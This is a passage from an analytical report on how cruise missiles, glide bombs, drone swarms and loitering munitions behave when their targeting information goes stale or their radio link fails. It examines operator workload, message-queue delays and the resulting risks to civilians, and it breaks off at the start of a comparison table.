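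Planners on shore prepared these missions well in advance, using lists of possible targets. Froggett thought this worked better against a long-standing adversary than in a fast-moving war, and added that the planners had had months to prepare for Iraq. Froggett reported that about 85% of the missiles hit their targets, but that figure does not show how many of the targets were still worth hitting or who was near them.

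The next major version, Block IV, also called the Tactical Tomahawk, added a two-way satellite link. *FY16 Navy Programs*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing, confirms that operators can redirect the missile to another target during flight. NAVAIR, the Navy command responsible for the missile, says it can also loiter over an area until a target appears and use a camera to show battle damage. In this role the Tomahawk works much like a loitering munition, but with a longer range and a heavier warhead.

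The link sends back the missile's condition and a snapshot of the ground. A snapshot is less useful than live video for spotting someone who walks into the area, but it can give operators a more recent view than they had before launch, as long as they have time to study it and reply. Mary Cummings, who researches human supervision of automated systems, built a simulated control station with two screens to study how people would manage several missiles. One screen showed every missile and target on a terrain map. The console used in the field may differ.

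It is unclear from public descriptions what the missile does if no message arrives. It probably continues to the target it already has, since it carries a complete mission at launch. In that case, the absence of a message has the same effect as approval, whether the operators checked and found nothing wrong, were busy, or had lost the link. Planners would also have to decide in advance whether a loitering missile that runs low on fuel should strike a target chosen before launch or come down somewhere empty, which would have very different consequences for people on the ground.

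The Navy has successfully updated Tomahawks in flight in several tests. In one, described by Naval Technology, the submarine USS *Cheyenne* launched a missile, and a naval special warfare group then supplied newer target data that changed the missile's path. Defence Blog's *U.S. Navy completes two flight tests with the newest Tomahawk cruise missile* reports that operators redirected missiles to different targets in two later flights of the current version, Block V. These flights show that operators can redirect a missile when the information and the link are both good, but they provide little evidence of how often that will be true in a war, when an enemy is jamming signals and the information is confused.

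### Back to moving ships

In January 2015 the Navy tested the link against a moving ship. The destroyer USS *Kidd* fired a Block IV missile on a planned mission, and a surveillance aircraft sent target information to a control centre in California, according to Shephard Media's *Tomahawk's moving target capability tested*. The missile changed course after receiving position updates and hit the ship, according to Navy Recognition's *US Navy test shows Tomahawk cruise missile with synthetic guidance can hit*.

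A missile guided only by position updates needs very recent ones just before impact. A ship at 30 knots moves about 15 metres per second, so a position ten seconds old can be wrong by 150 metres, roughly the length of a destroyer. Predicting the ship's course reduces the error unless the ship turns. If the updates stop a few minutes before impact, the missile could easily miss.

The Maritime Strike Tomahawk, or Block Va, adds a seeker that can find the ship, so the link only has to bring the missile close enough. If the latest position is ten minutes old when the missile arrives, a 30-knot ship is within 5 nautical miles of that position, in an area of about 79 square nautical miles. At the invented density of neutral ships, there is a 96% chance that the first ship the missile meets is the target, compared with 16% for the sighting that was an hour old at launch. This improvement requires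 someone to watch the target during the flight.

The seeker does not determine which ship the missile should attack. If jamming cuts the link soon after launch, the missile cannot receive new orders, much like its 1980s predecessor, although a modern seeker may be better at recognising ships. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks RTX Raytheon to upgrade navigation, communications, and jam hardening* (2026) lists better communications and resistance to electronic warfare among the improvements in Block V.

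DOT&E doubted in 2016 that the Navy planned enough tests of the anti-ship Tomahawk. It wanted 36 test flights and warned that the existing simulation, built for attacks on land, was inadequate for a very different environment and different targets. A year later DOT&E reduced the number to 16, on condition that the Navy developed a suitable simulation. Even 36 flights is a small sample for detecting mistakes involving neutral ships. If a missile chose the wrong ship 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no such mistake would be 16% in 36 flights and 44% in 16 flights. A good simulation could cover many more arrangements of ships, but its results would depend on how realistically it represented them.

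The Maritime Strike Tomahawk reached early operational capability on surface warships in the last quarter of fiscal 2025, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Authorizes Buy of 837 Anti-Ship Tomahawk Missile Seekers*. Army Recognition gives fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, as the planned date for the next stage, initial operational capability. It also states that the missile was used in combat against Iran in 2026. Sauer and Fabey (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, say only that a black missile fired by the destroyer USS *Spruance* was "possibly" the Maritime Strike version. A photograph of a launch cannot show whether anyone sent the missile an update. In August 2026 the U.S. Navy (2026) announced a $22.9 billion contract to accelerate production of the whole Tomahawk family.

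### One operator and sixteen missiles

Operators of earlier Tomahawks had nothing to do after launch. Cummings pointed out that once operators could redirect missiles in flight, they had to keep watching and replanning. A salvo of missiles might need new orders all at once.

In one experiment, Cummings tested how many missiles one person could handle by having 42 US Navy personnel control 8, 12 or 16 of them from the simulated station. The missiles flew themselves, and the participants' main job was to reassign them to urgent targets that appeared during the flight. They also had secondary tasks of varying difficulty. The experiment measured three aspects of performance, as well as situation awareness, or how well participants kept track of what was happening.

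With 16 missiles, all three performance measures and situation awareness fell significantly, so the limit for this task seems to lie between 12 and 16. Studies of air traffic controllers had found a similar drop when the number of aircraft rose from 10 or 11 to 17. The missile results also suggested that performance gets worse once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time.

That percentage is more useful than the number of missiles because some missiles need much more attention than others. Suppose an operator has to check each missile's surroundings every ten minutes, and each check takes one minute. Seven missiles would take up 70% of the operator's time. One person couldn't handle 16, which would need 16 minutes of checks every ten minutes. Participants in the experiment mainly matched missiles to new targets. Looking for a family in a courtyard could take much longer, so 12 missiles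 is probably too many for one person who must also decide whether each strike should still go ahead.

Delays grow sharply as the operator gets busier. In a standard model of a queue, requests arrive at random, the time each one takes also varies at random (following an exponential distribution), and one person handles them in turn. If handling takes s minutes on average and the person is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average wait is

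s × ρ/(1 − ρ).

If each request takes the operator one minute to handle, a new request waits 2.3 minutes when the operator is busy 70% of the time and 9 minutes at 90%. A missile at 500 knots flies 19 nautical miles in 2.3 minutes and 75 in 9 minutes. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argue in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that estimates of how many drones one person can control must include such waiting times, because a long enough wait could cause the system to fail.

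Messages from colleagues add to the controller's workload. Another of Cummings's papers describes the first attempt to measure how much instant messaging interferes with this kind of missile control. Officers will naturally ask the controller whether a strike is on schedule, but a question that arrives while the controller is trying to redirect a missile may delay the correction by longer than it takes to answer.

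Software could put the most urgent missile at the top of the list, but it needs a way to judge urgency. Time to impact is easy to calculate, but the chance that civilians have arrived is much harder to estimate. A missile with forty minutes left may also need attention sooner than one with ten if the first must take a long detour to reach its new target.

### An abort order for a glide bomb

StormBreaker, a 250-pound American glide bomb, also has a data link. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*, controllers in the air or on the ground can send it target updates and abort the mission after release. Public accounts of the Tomahawk emphasise redirection instead. Redirecting a missile to empty ground could serve the same purpose as an abort, if planners have already chosen a place it can reach.

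An order to abort can be simpler than an order to strike a new target. The sender only needs to know that the attack should stop, while redirecting the weapon requires another target and current information about it. But a glide bomb has no engine and cannot climb or return, so it still has to come down somewhere after an abort.

Letting controllers on the ground send orders could help, because they may see civilians that the aircraft's crew cannot. It also requires deciding in advance whose order counts if two controllers disagree. Since a mistaken abort usually does less harm than a mistaken strike, it would make sense to let more people stop an attack than redirect one.

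StormBreaker's link is encrypted, which should make false orders harder to send. But encryption also adds work, and a controller without the right keys cannot use the link even when the radio signal is clear. The Pentagon's testers want the services to simplify the weapon's cryptographic procedures.

Data links also add to a weapon's cost. CNAS gives the example of LOCAAS, a small American weapon that could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially in larger areas or on longer missions. A data link could have let the weapon send requests for human input, but it would have raised the cost and created new vulnerabilities. When many cheap weapons fly together, they may also have to share one link with limited bandwidth.

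### What an update needs

A successful update needs a working link, fresh information, an operator who is free to act and enough remaining flight time. The first three affect how much flight time is enough. Suppose a family arrives at the target. The report takes two minutes to reach the operator, who is busy with another missile for two more. The operator then takes three minutes to decide, and it takes another minute for the order to reach the missile and the missile to turn away. With these delays, the correction comes too late if the family arrives in the last eight minutes of the flight.

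NAVAIR's *Arleigh Burke-Class Destroyer USS MILIUS Launches Tomahawk in West Coast Test* describes a Tomahawk that flew 511 nautical miles in an hour and 11 minutes. If the report took two minutes, operators could not correct anything that happened in the last eight minutes of that flight, or 11% of it. If the report took 20 minutes, as was typical in the early exercises, they could not correct anything that happened in the last 26 minutes, or 37%. A faster report would therefore help them far more than a slightly quicker satellite message.

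All of this depends on someone watching the target. At Minab, the correction was stuck in a separate database, so even a perfect link to the missile would have carried no new information.

A long flight need not be more dangerous than a short one if somebody is watching and the link works, because only changes in the last eight minutes come too late for the operators to correct, whether the weapon flies for half an hour or three hours. If the link fails at launch, the operators cannot correct any change, and a three-hour flight allows six times as long for one to happen as a half-hour flight.

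## Flight tests of munitions and drones that carry their rules when cut off

Two American programmes tried to make weapons less dependent on a working communications link. Engineers loaded rules into a group of bombs or drones before the flight and wrote software that let the group choose among targets within those rules. The Air Force tested this with glide bombs in its Golden Horde programme. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested it with drones in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme.

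### A playbook for bombs

The Air Force made Golden Horde one of its priority programmes in 2019. According to AFCEA's *Air Force Advances Weapons That Collaborate*, engineers at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) took the laser seeker out of a Small Diameter Bomb to make room for a seeker that homes in on GPS jammers, a radio for exchanging messages with other bombs, and a processor that ran the software coordinating them.

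Planners wrote the mission constraints before take-off. The programme's manager, Norma Taylor, described them in Defense News' *US Air Force gears up for first flight test of Golden Horde*. Planners give the bombs an engagement zone, a list of known targets inside it and an order of priority. The bombs may switch to a more important target if they find one in the zone. Taylor also said that operators must specify where the weapons "can and can't engage", which suggests that planners can mark no-strike areas too. AFRL's accounts of the three test flights do not mention any no-strike areas.

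Within these limits the bombs follow "plays", a term from American football. AFRL's *Golden Horde Colosseum* defines a play as a group behaviour that the software switches on or off when preset conditions hold. Planners approve a playbook for each mission, which also specifies what should happen if the bombs find no acceptable option. In an example from Defense News, a pilot fires four bombs at one target, and on the way one of them detects a more important target. Two bombs divert to it and the other two continue to the original target.

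AFRL calls the bombs semi-autonomous because a person has selected the targets, or groups of targets, in advance. That person does so before the aircraft takes off, and the software then picks from the list using whatever its sensors can measure. A seeker built to find jammers can detect one that an enemy has just switched on, but it can't detect civilians.

Letting bombs switch targets can also make an outdated priority list more harmful. Suppose planners ranked a position first because a missile launcher stood there at dawn, but the launcher has since left and villagers are sheltering in a building next to the position. If a play sends spare bombs to the highest-ranked position, more bombs would fall on the villagers than if each bomb had kept its original target.

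### The test of December 2020

An F-16 released the first two modified bombs over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 15 December 2020, according to AFRL. *Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs* (McRell, 2021), an account from the test squadron, gives the date as 13 December.

AFRL reported that the bombs quickly made radio contact and that their seekers detected a GPS jammer. The software checked the jammer against the preloaded rules and determined that it was not the most important target. The bombs then exchanged data and identified the two most important targets. Because of an "improper weapon software load", the new guidance commands never reached the navigation system, and both bombs instead hit what AFRL calls a "fail-safe target location".

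The programme's principal investigator, Steven Stockbridge, was "very pleased" with the result because the networking had worked and the team understood the fault. Air Force Magazine reported the same flight as a failure to hit the right target. Both descriptions are fair, since the new technology did most of what its designers wanted but the bombs landed in the wrong place.

The fault was inside the bombs, and the radio was working. A corrected boundary or an order to break off would probably have failed too if it had needed the same connection to the navigation system. An automatic reply from the radio would only have confirmed that the message had arrived. To know that a correction has taken effect, operators need confirmation that the weapon has changed course.

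Releasing two bombs did not help either, because both had the same fault. An outdated constraint can likewise affect a whole group. If planners copy an outdated no-strike list into six bombs, the bombs can exchange messages throughout the flight without any of them receiving the address missing from the list.

### Fail-safe locations also go out of date

A fail-safe location is where a weapon goes if it has no valid target or cannot steer to one. People choose it before launch, using what they know at the time, so it is a mission constraint and can become outdated like any other.

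AFRL's phrase could refer to either a default target or empty ground. Hitting a default target would be a strike under the original plan, while hitting empty ground would be more like an abort, as long as the ground is still empty.

Range staff at White Sands can keep people away from where a bomb might land. In a war, planners might choose an empty field from a photograph taken three hours before release, after which the bomb glides for perhaps five minutes. At the invented rates used for the farmland in the first section, the chance that civilians are in the field at impact is about 16%. If the photograph were taken at release, the chance would be below 2%, so nearly all the risk in this example builds up before release. A loitering munition would add hours of flight, during which the information used to choose its fail-safe location would become further out of date.

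The real risk may be higher than the model's estimate, because planners look for ground away from the fighting and so do people fleeing it. The field is also likely to get less attention than the target, which cameras follow until the last moment. The most recent image of the field may be the photograph from the planning office.

One location may not be enough for a whole flight, because a glide bomb loses height as it flies and the area it can reach shrinks. A field within reach in the first minute may be out of range by the third. Planners would then need several locations, each with its own last look. They would also have to decide whether bombs that share a fault should all go to the same location. Sending six bombs to one field would be much worse for anyone there, but sending them to six different fields would make it more likely that at least one hits somebody.

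A commander could set a validity period for the fail-safe location, as for the other constraints, starting when the photograph was taken. The crew would then not release the bomb if the photograph was too old, even if they had just checked the target. After release, operators could send a new fail-safe location along with a new target, but that would not have helped in December 2020 if the fault had blocked both.

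### Four bombs, then six

The team corrected the software, checked it in simulations that included the real hardware, and flew again on 19 February 2021. AFRL reported that four bombs made contact with each other, identified a target that appeared during the test, divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times. AFRL cancelled its planned flights of a collaborative version of an air-launched decoy.

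The last flight, on 25 May 2021, tested whether people could change the plan after release. Two F-16s dropped six bombs, four from one aircraft and two from the other, and the bombs joined a radio network with a ground station. According to AFRL (2021), the station sent an in-flight update directing the group to attack a new high-priority target. Two bombs hit a single location together, and two others made a coordinated attack on separate targets. AFRL announced that the flight met its three objectives: the larger network, the update and the simultaneous strike.

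The update shows that an outside message can redirect a group of bombs already following preloaded rules, much as operators can redirect a Tomahawk. AFRL did not publish how long the bombs took to change course after the message was sent, or how old the information behind it was. It also did not list recalling the weapons, shrinking the engagement zone or removing a target as an objective of any of the three flights, though these corrections matter most when civilians arrive. Colonel Garry Haase, who ran the laboratory's munitions directorate, told Defense News that the Air Force's wider network might eventually relay changes in the rules of engagement to such weapons.

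Two flights without the loading problem are also too few to show that it will not return. If an error affected one flight in ten, two flights would both be free of it 81% of the time.

### CODE and the commander's intent

CODE's drones were meant to do more than the bombs, operating over long distances and against moving targets. DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018) describes aircraft that find, track, identify and attack targets under established rules of engagement, with one person supervising the group. In early flights at China Lake in California, teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon used CODE's software to control the direction, height, speed and sensors of small Tigershark drones. DARPA then chose Raytheon to finish the work.

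Before CODE, a drone that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission. Under CODE, a commander gave a group of drones its objectives and supervised while the link worked. The drones shared what their sensors detected, divided the tasks and planned routes. If the link failed, they kept working towards the same objectives, but could change how they pursued them and take on targets that appeared later. In DARPA's words, the vehicles "retained mission plan intent".

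A commander's intent can stay useful longer than a detailed plan. If an enemy moves a radar by two kilometres, a drone on a fixed route may miss it, but a drone with orders to destroy radars in the area can look for it. Suppose, however, that the commander wanted the radars destroyed so that transport aircraft could pass, and headquarters then cancels their flight. A group of drones that has lost contact will go on looking for the radars, and its ability to adapt makes it more likely to destroy them even though this is no longer needed.

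DARPA tested the software in two larger series of flights at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes a three-week series with up to six real drones and 24 virtual ones. They searched for and engaged planned and pop-up targets behind simulated air defences, with communications and GPS unavailable for long periods. In the final demonstration in February 2019, six Tigersharks flew four runs alongside up to 14 virtual aircraft. DARPA (2019) reported that they achieved their objectives without communications or GPS.

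These tests examined whether the drones could go on working as a group. The targets, threats and countermeasures in the final demonstration were virtual, and DARPA published no count of mistaken targets. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft that would eventually carry the software. The testers scaled the virtual threats to match, which makes the tactics easier to compare. This scaling does not help estimate how often civilians would enter the area, because their walking speed does not depend on the aircraft.

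To find out how the software handles a stale constraint, testers would have to change the situation after cutting the link. They could move a friendly company into the zone or call off the operation, then count every drone that still attacked as a failure, even if it completed its objectives.

### What became of the software

The Navy's aviation command took over CODE in 2019 and offered it to the other services, along with a development laboratory. According to AFCEA, Golden Horde's engineers worked on a third version of the CODE architecture. The Air Force had never intended to field the modified bomb. After the May 2021 flight, it turned Golden Horde into the Colosseum, a set of simulations and small stand-in drones for testing such software. *AFRL, Defense Innovation Unit launch new phase of Golden Horde Vanguard program* (Sprague, 2021) describes a competition in which companies tried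 out their technologies there.

The missing tests are well suited to simulation. Haase pointed out that it lets engineers study large groups of weapons without paying for real ones. Engineers could also run the same attack thousands of times, with a column of refugees arriving at a different moment in each run.

An Air Force adviser praised CODE because engineers can easily move it between aircraft and write new tactics from one mission to the next. Reusing the software also carries a risk, because a play written for a bomb that glides for a few minutes may depend on the engagement zone staying unchanged for that long. On a drone that circles for hours, the same play would need a validity period or a new check of the zone.

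### Why more updates can mean older information

CODE's drones exchanged few messages because the designers expected jamming. Even on a working link, sending fewer messages can sometimes keep a weapon's information more current. Messages queue for a radio link just as missiles queue for a busy operator, so if operators send messages too quickly, each new one waits behind older ones.

Kaul, Yates and Gruteser worked out the effect in 2012 for the simplest such queue. Let m be the rate at which the link can deliver messages and r the share of its capacity in use. The average age of the information at the receiving end is

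(1/m) × (1 + 1/r + r²/(1 − r)).

The 1 inside the brackets stands for the time to send a message. The term 1/r comes from the gaps between messages and shrinks as operators send messages more often. The last term comes from waiting in the queue and grows very quickly as the link fills. Yates and colleagues give r ≈ 0.53 as the best compromise, which leaves the link idle almost half the time.

The table applies the formula to a link that takes 10 seconds on average to send a message. The last column shows the result when each new message interrupts and replaces any older one, which removes the waiting term.

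| Share of capacity in use | Average gap between messages | Average age, sent in order | Average age, newest replaces older |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 s | 110 s | 110 s |
| 30% | 33 s | 45 s | 43 s |
| 53% | 19 s | 35 s | 29 s |
| 70% | 14 s | 41 s | 24 s |
| 90% | 11 s | 102 s | 21 s |

At 90%, a message waits an average of 90 seconds and then takes 10 seconds to send. A truck at 60 km/h travels about 1.7 km in 102 seconds, compared with roughly 600 metres in 35 seconds. An operator who responds to a confusing battle by sending position reports almost twice as often could make the weapon's information about the truck nearly three times as old.

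The formula assumes a single stream of messages, created at random moments regardless of how busy the link is. The time each message takes to send follows an exponential distribution. The link sends everything in order, loses nothing and never fails, and each message is completely fresh when it joins the queue. Yates and Kaul (2016) acknowledge in *The Age of Information* that such models are often too simple for real networks. However, the effect does not depend on sending times being random. If each message takes exactly 10 seconds to send, a formula in the survey by Yates and colleagues gives an average age of 31 seconds when the link is busy 53% of the time and 58 seconds when it is busy 90% of the time.

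The average age rises when several bombs share the link. If a ground station sends separate messages to six bombs and uses 53% of the link's capacity, Yates and Kaul's formula for several streams gives an average age of about 132 seconds for each bomb. If all six need the same correction, a single broadcast returns the average to 35 seconds.

Letting a new message replace the one being sent can leave the weapon with older information. If every message takes exactly 10 seconds to send and operators create them three times as fast as the link can carry them, most never finish, and the average age climbs to 67 seconds. Letting the current message finish and replacing only those still waiting avoids this problem.

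The other drawback is that replacing an old message is safe only if the new one contains everything that still matters. A truck's new position makes its old one unnecessary. But if one message adds a clinic to the no-strike list and the next moves the boundary, deleting the first leaves the clinic unprotected. Each update should therefore carry the full set of current constraints, even though longer messages take longer to send.

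All of these figures are small by comparison if the information was already old when it reached the link. *On the Age of Information in Single-Server Queues with Aged Updates* (Miguelez, Ayesta and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average initial age adds to the total, as long as it is unrelated to the gaps between deliveries. If reports are already 20 minutes old, as in the early Tomahawk exercises, the average total age is 20 minutes 35 seconds at the best setting and 21 minutes 42 seconds on the overloaded link.

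A message based on an early photograph can arrive after one based on a later photograph, and so replace the receiver's information with older information. The weapon's software should therefore compare when the photographs were taken and keep the constraint based on the most recent one.

Waiting for several sensors to confirm a change also takes time. Monzon Baeza (2026), in *Decision Age*, studies rules that require k out of n sensors to report before a system acts. If each sensor reports once every P seconds, with a delay of d and no coordination between them, the evidence behind the decision has an average age of

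d + P × k/(n + 1).

If three sensors each report once a minute with a five-second delay, and any one report is enough, the information is 20 seconds old on average. The average rises to 35 seconds if two must report and 50 if all three must. Requiring agreement can prevent a mistaken identification, and in Kabul that would have mattered far more than having information 30 seconds newer. A commander could require all three sensors to agree before a strike but cancel it on a report from any one.

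## Loitering munitions and attack drones that lose their radio link

Golden Horde's bombs flew for only a few minutes, so their rules had little time to go out of date. A loitering munition may fly for hours, and someone has to decide before launch what it will do if its operators can no longer reach it. This decision matters little for Israel's Harpy, which does not need its operators after launch.

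### Harpy

Harpy dates from the 1980s and 1990s and finds and attacks air defence radars. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it a "fully autonomous" fire-and-forget weapon in the brochure *HARPY* (2025), and says on its website that crews can launch it without knowing where the target is. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) gives its advertised endurance as nine hours.

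Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* describes the Harpy drone's flight. The crew programs a route and patrol area before launch. In flight, the seeker detects radar signals, and the software compares each one with a library of hostile transmitters. If a signal matches, the drone dives almost vertically and explodes just above the antenna.

Harpy's target description is a list of radio signals. It goes out of date slowly, because an air defence radar rarely becomes a civilian object, but the signal does not show what is next to the radar or who now owns it. Six hours into the flight, the radar's crew might park it beside a block of flats, or friendly troops might capture it and switch it on. An armoured column averaging 20 km/h covers 180 km in nine hours, so a patrol area that was deep in enemy territory at launch could contain friendly forces by the end of the flight.

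Harpy has one default-to-abort rule. If the radar goes silent before impact, the drone can break off its dive and go back to circling. This gives the radar's crew, but not the people who launched the drone, a way to stop the attack. The rule doesn't account for civilians, so the drone will still hit a radar that keeps transmitting beside a crowded street.

If Harpy finds no radar, it destroys itself over an area the crew chose before launch. Information about that area goes out of date, just as it does for Golden Horde's fail-safe locations. At the invented rates for the farmland, a check made nine hours earlier is practically useless for knowing who is there now. Open sea would be a good choice if it is within reach. According to Defense Update, one battery of three trucks can launch up to 54 Harpies. If none of them found a radar, all 54 could explode over ground that nobody had looked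 at since the morning.

### Harop and the operator's veto

The Harop is a later IAI munition with a camera and a data link, so an operator can choose the target. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) advertises nine hours of endurance and an operator who supervises the attack and can abort it. An older FlightGlobal report gave an endurance of six hours and described a satellite link that allowed targets to be selected throughout the flight.

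Bode and Watts identify four points at which the operator has control: choosing the area, changing the route, inspecting the target before approving the strike, and calling off the attack if the situation changes. According to IAI, the operator can attack again with the same Harop after calling off an attack. Much less is therefore lost by aborting than with a glide bomb, which has to come down somewhere. An operator who sees an unexplained figure near the target can break off and look again, losing only a few minutes.

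After the link is lost, the only human decision still in effect is the choice of area, which may be hours old. IAI also advertises immunity to satellite-navigation jamming, but that only helps the Harop determine its position and does not restore the video or deliver an abort order. IAI does not explain in the brochure what the Harop does when the control link fails. One design might circle and eventually destroy itself, while another might finish a dive that the operator had already approved. A company could truthfully advertise either design as having a human in the loop.

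The smaller Mini Harpy combines a camera with a radar seeker. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement" of stationary and moving targets "of all types", and IAI's website lists both fully autonomous and human-controlled operation. The choice between them is a mission constraint. If a crew selects human control and the link then fails, the software needs a rule that keeps the weapon in that mode. Without that rule, the weapon could start attacking without human permission.

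### Human approval in 24 munitions

Bode and Watts compared 24 loitering munitions from ten countries. They relied on public information, starting with manufacturers and defence ministries, and native speakers helped with Chinese and Russian material. They described each munition's functions in words instead of scoring them.

The selection favours leading manufacturers, newer exporters and weapons used in combat, though it also includes some cancelled projects. Eight of the munitions are Israeli and four are American. The counts below therefore describe only these 24 models.

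| Feature | Number of the 24 |
|---|---|
| Some automated navigation | 24 |
| Advertised for populated areas | 18 |
| Can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people | 14 |
| Apparently advertised or described as having software that recognises targets or objects | At least 8 |
| Designed mainly to attack radars | 3 |

Most of the 24 munitions reportedly let the operator call off a strike as well as approve it. But Bode and Watts describe a latent ability to strike without approval. If these munitions have it, approval may be a software setting that an army could change. The researchers could not establish which settings armies use. They warn that companies may emphasize a weapon's autonomy when selling it and downplay it before the United Nations.

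Human approval during a normal flight is also little evidence of how a munition behaves without a link. The catalogue covers target recognition, human control and navigation, but has no separate entry for what each munition does when it loses contact. Buyers and regulators would need that information to know whether "human in the loop" still applies when the link is jammed.

Even with a good link, an operator can rush approvals. The Polish company WB Group claims that one operator can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions in a coordinated attack. If all ten find targets at the same time and the operator takes a minute to check each one, the operator won't get to the last target for nine minutes. The Warmate can fly for only about an hour, which adds pressure to approve quickly.

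The anti-personnel models have ranges of 5 to 50 km, so the area within reach varies from about 79 to 7,854 square kilometres. Watching the largest area as closely as the smallest would require a hundred times the coverage, so in practice a staff would have to confine the search to a small part of what the munition can reach.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a loitering munition attacked people without a radio link comes from the civil war in Libya. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that Turkish-backed forces of the Tripoli government used drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Turkish Kargu-2 to hunt down the retreating troops and supply convoys of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that operators had programmed these systems to attack without needing a data connection.

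The Kargu-2 is a 7 kg quadcopter with a range of 10 km and an endurance of 30 minutes. The panel gives no date or place for the Kargu-2's strikes. Its account begins with an offensive announced on 27 March 2020, and a table of arms transfers lists the Kargu-2 as identified in Libya on 27 May. As Bode and Watts point out, the claim takes up one paragraph of a report of more than 500 pages, and the panel does not say whether the munition was in autonomous or manual mode.

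Without a connection, the Kargu-2 could have attacked in at least three ways: by flying to coordinates that someone had entered, by continuing to follow a vehicle that someone had selected on the video feed, or by searching for a target itself. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests a search. In a 2018 promotional video, the manufacturer, STM, advertised that the drone could "fire-and-forget" after someone entered the target's coordinates. The video also showed the drone apparently identifying a parked pick-up truck before striking it.

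After the panel's report appeared, STM stopped calling the Kargu-2 an "autonomous" attack drone. It still advertised autonomous navigation but insisted that the drone cannot attack until an operator presses the button. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed only its language, not the technology. STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate in 2018 and a reputation to protect in 2021, so neither version establishes what happened in Libya.

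UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* adds that witnesses on the ground could hardly have told whether the drone was autonomous or under human control, because the two look the same. Records of the drone's settings and radio traffic would be much better evidence.

It is also uncertain whether the Kargu-2 killed anyone. An article from The Verge, which the ICRC reprinted in its casebook, quotes the panel as reporting that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties". In the panel's own text, those words refer to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems. The systems' crews may well have died, but the passage is weaker evidence of autonomous attacks on people than the article makes it seem.

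The Libyan case shows another way a target can change after launch. A soldier who was fighting may be wounded or trying to surrender by the time the drone arrives, and the law then forbids the attack. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu doubts that image recognition could reliably detect an internal injury or an unconscious person. Software might recognise that someone has dropped a rifle, but a badly wounded soldier may be unable to let go of it.

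Nasu nevertheless argues that commanders can lawfully use such drones offline if they take all feasible precautions and confine the drones to places where they expect no civilians. This argument is more persuasive for the Kargu-2, whose battery lasts half an hour, than for a munition that flies all day. At the rates invented for the farmland example, the chance that civilians are present rises from zero to about 7.5% in 30 minutes. A commander would still not meet Nasu's condition if they based their expectation on a photograph taken that morning.

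### Keeping a lock under jamming

In Ukraine, both armies jam drones so heavily that crews have to expect to lose contact. A low-flying drone can also lose its signal behind a hill or buildings. Both sides have fitted some drones with long fibre-optic cables, which carry video and commands and are immune to radio jamming. The cable lets a person control the drone until impact, but it adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break.

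Another way to handle a lost link is to use software that locks onto a target. The operator marks a vehicle on the video, and the software follows that patch of the picture from frame to frame and steers towards it, even after the link fails. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade, says its munition follows a designated moving target without further steering by the operator. Software that searches for a target instead compares everything in view with a target description, so the munition may strike an object that nobody has looked at.

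If a drone flying at 100 km/h loses its link 500 metres from a vehicle that its operator has marked, it reaches the vehicle 18 seconds later. At the farmland's arrival rate, the chance that civilians enter the area in that time is about 0.1%. On a street where someone walks into the area once a minute on average, the chance is 26%. Keeping a lock is therefore much safer than searching for half an hour, but it can still be dangerous in a town.

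The software may also switch its lock to the wrong vehicle if the target passes behind a tree and a similar vehicle comes out. Designers have to decide whether losing the lock ends the attack or lets the drone look for the target again. If the drone may accept anything that resembles the original target, it is now searching for targets, although the operator approved only one vehicle.

Some long-range drones normally fly without contact with an operator. Bode and Watts cite analysts who say the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia has used widely against Ukraine, flies to coordinates loaded before launch and could not hit moving targets, though it could possibly receive new coordinates in flight. The danger to civilians depends on whether the coordinates were right and who has since moved close to them. The drone cannot choose a different target on its own, but it will also hit a building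 that soldiers left the day before.

Ukraine's military intelligence said in June 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. That would go well beyond keeping a lock on a target already chosen. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, and examining captured hardware can show what a drone can do more easily than how its crews used it.

### The attack on Russian airfields

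On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian airfields with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia in trucks. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the attack used 117 drones. The SBU said they had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters they estimated about 20.

The SBU later said that operators and software had shared control of the drones. It said that when some drones lost their signal, software took over and continued the mission along a planned route, and the warhead detonated automatically at the designated target. The SBU carried out the attack, and pictures of burning bombers cannot confirm which drones still had a link.

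By that account, planners had chosen the airfields and the type of aircraft, so the drones did not roam in search of targets. The trucks had parked close enough for the flights to take minutes. A bomber on a military airfield is a military objective by nature. If one had taken off since the last satellite image, the drone might have hit an empty parking place. The greater risk to civilians was probably along the route from the truck to the airfield fence, where a damaged drone could come down on a road or a house.

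Ukrainian accounts also describe training the software on pictures of Soviet-built bombers in a museum. A retired bomber on display has the same outline as one in service, so recognising the shape alone would not have been enough to identify a target. The planned route confined the software's search to the right airfield.

The operation is a strong example of drones continuing a narrowly defined mission after losing their link, but it may be a poor guide to ordinary fighting. Bombers are large, distinctive and often parked in the open, and the SBU had many months to prepare. A drone looking for a supply truck near a front-line town would have a much vaguer target description and many more civilian vehicles it could mistake for the target.

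### Choosing a response to a lost link

The table compares the main things a munition could do when contact ends.

| Response | Military cost | Risk to civilians |
|---|---|---|
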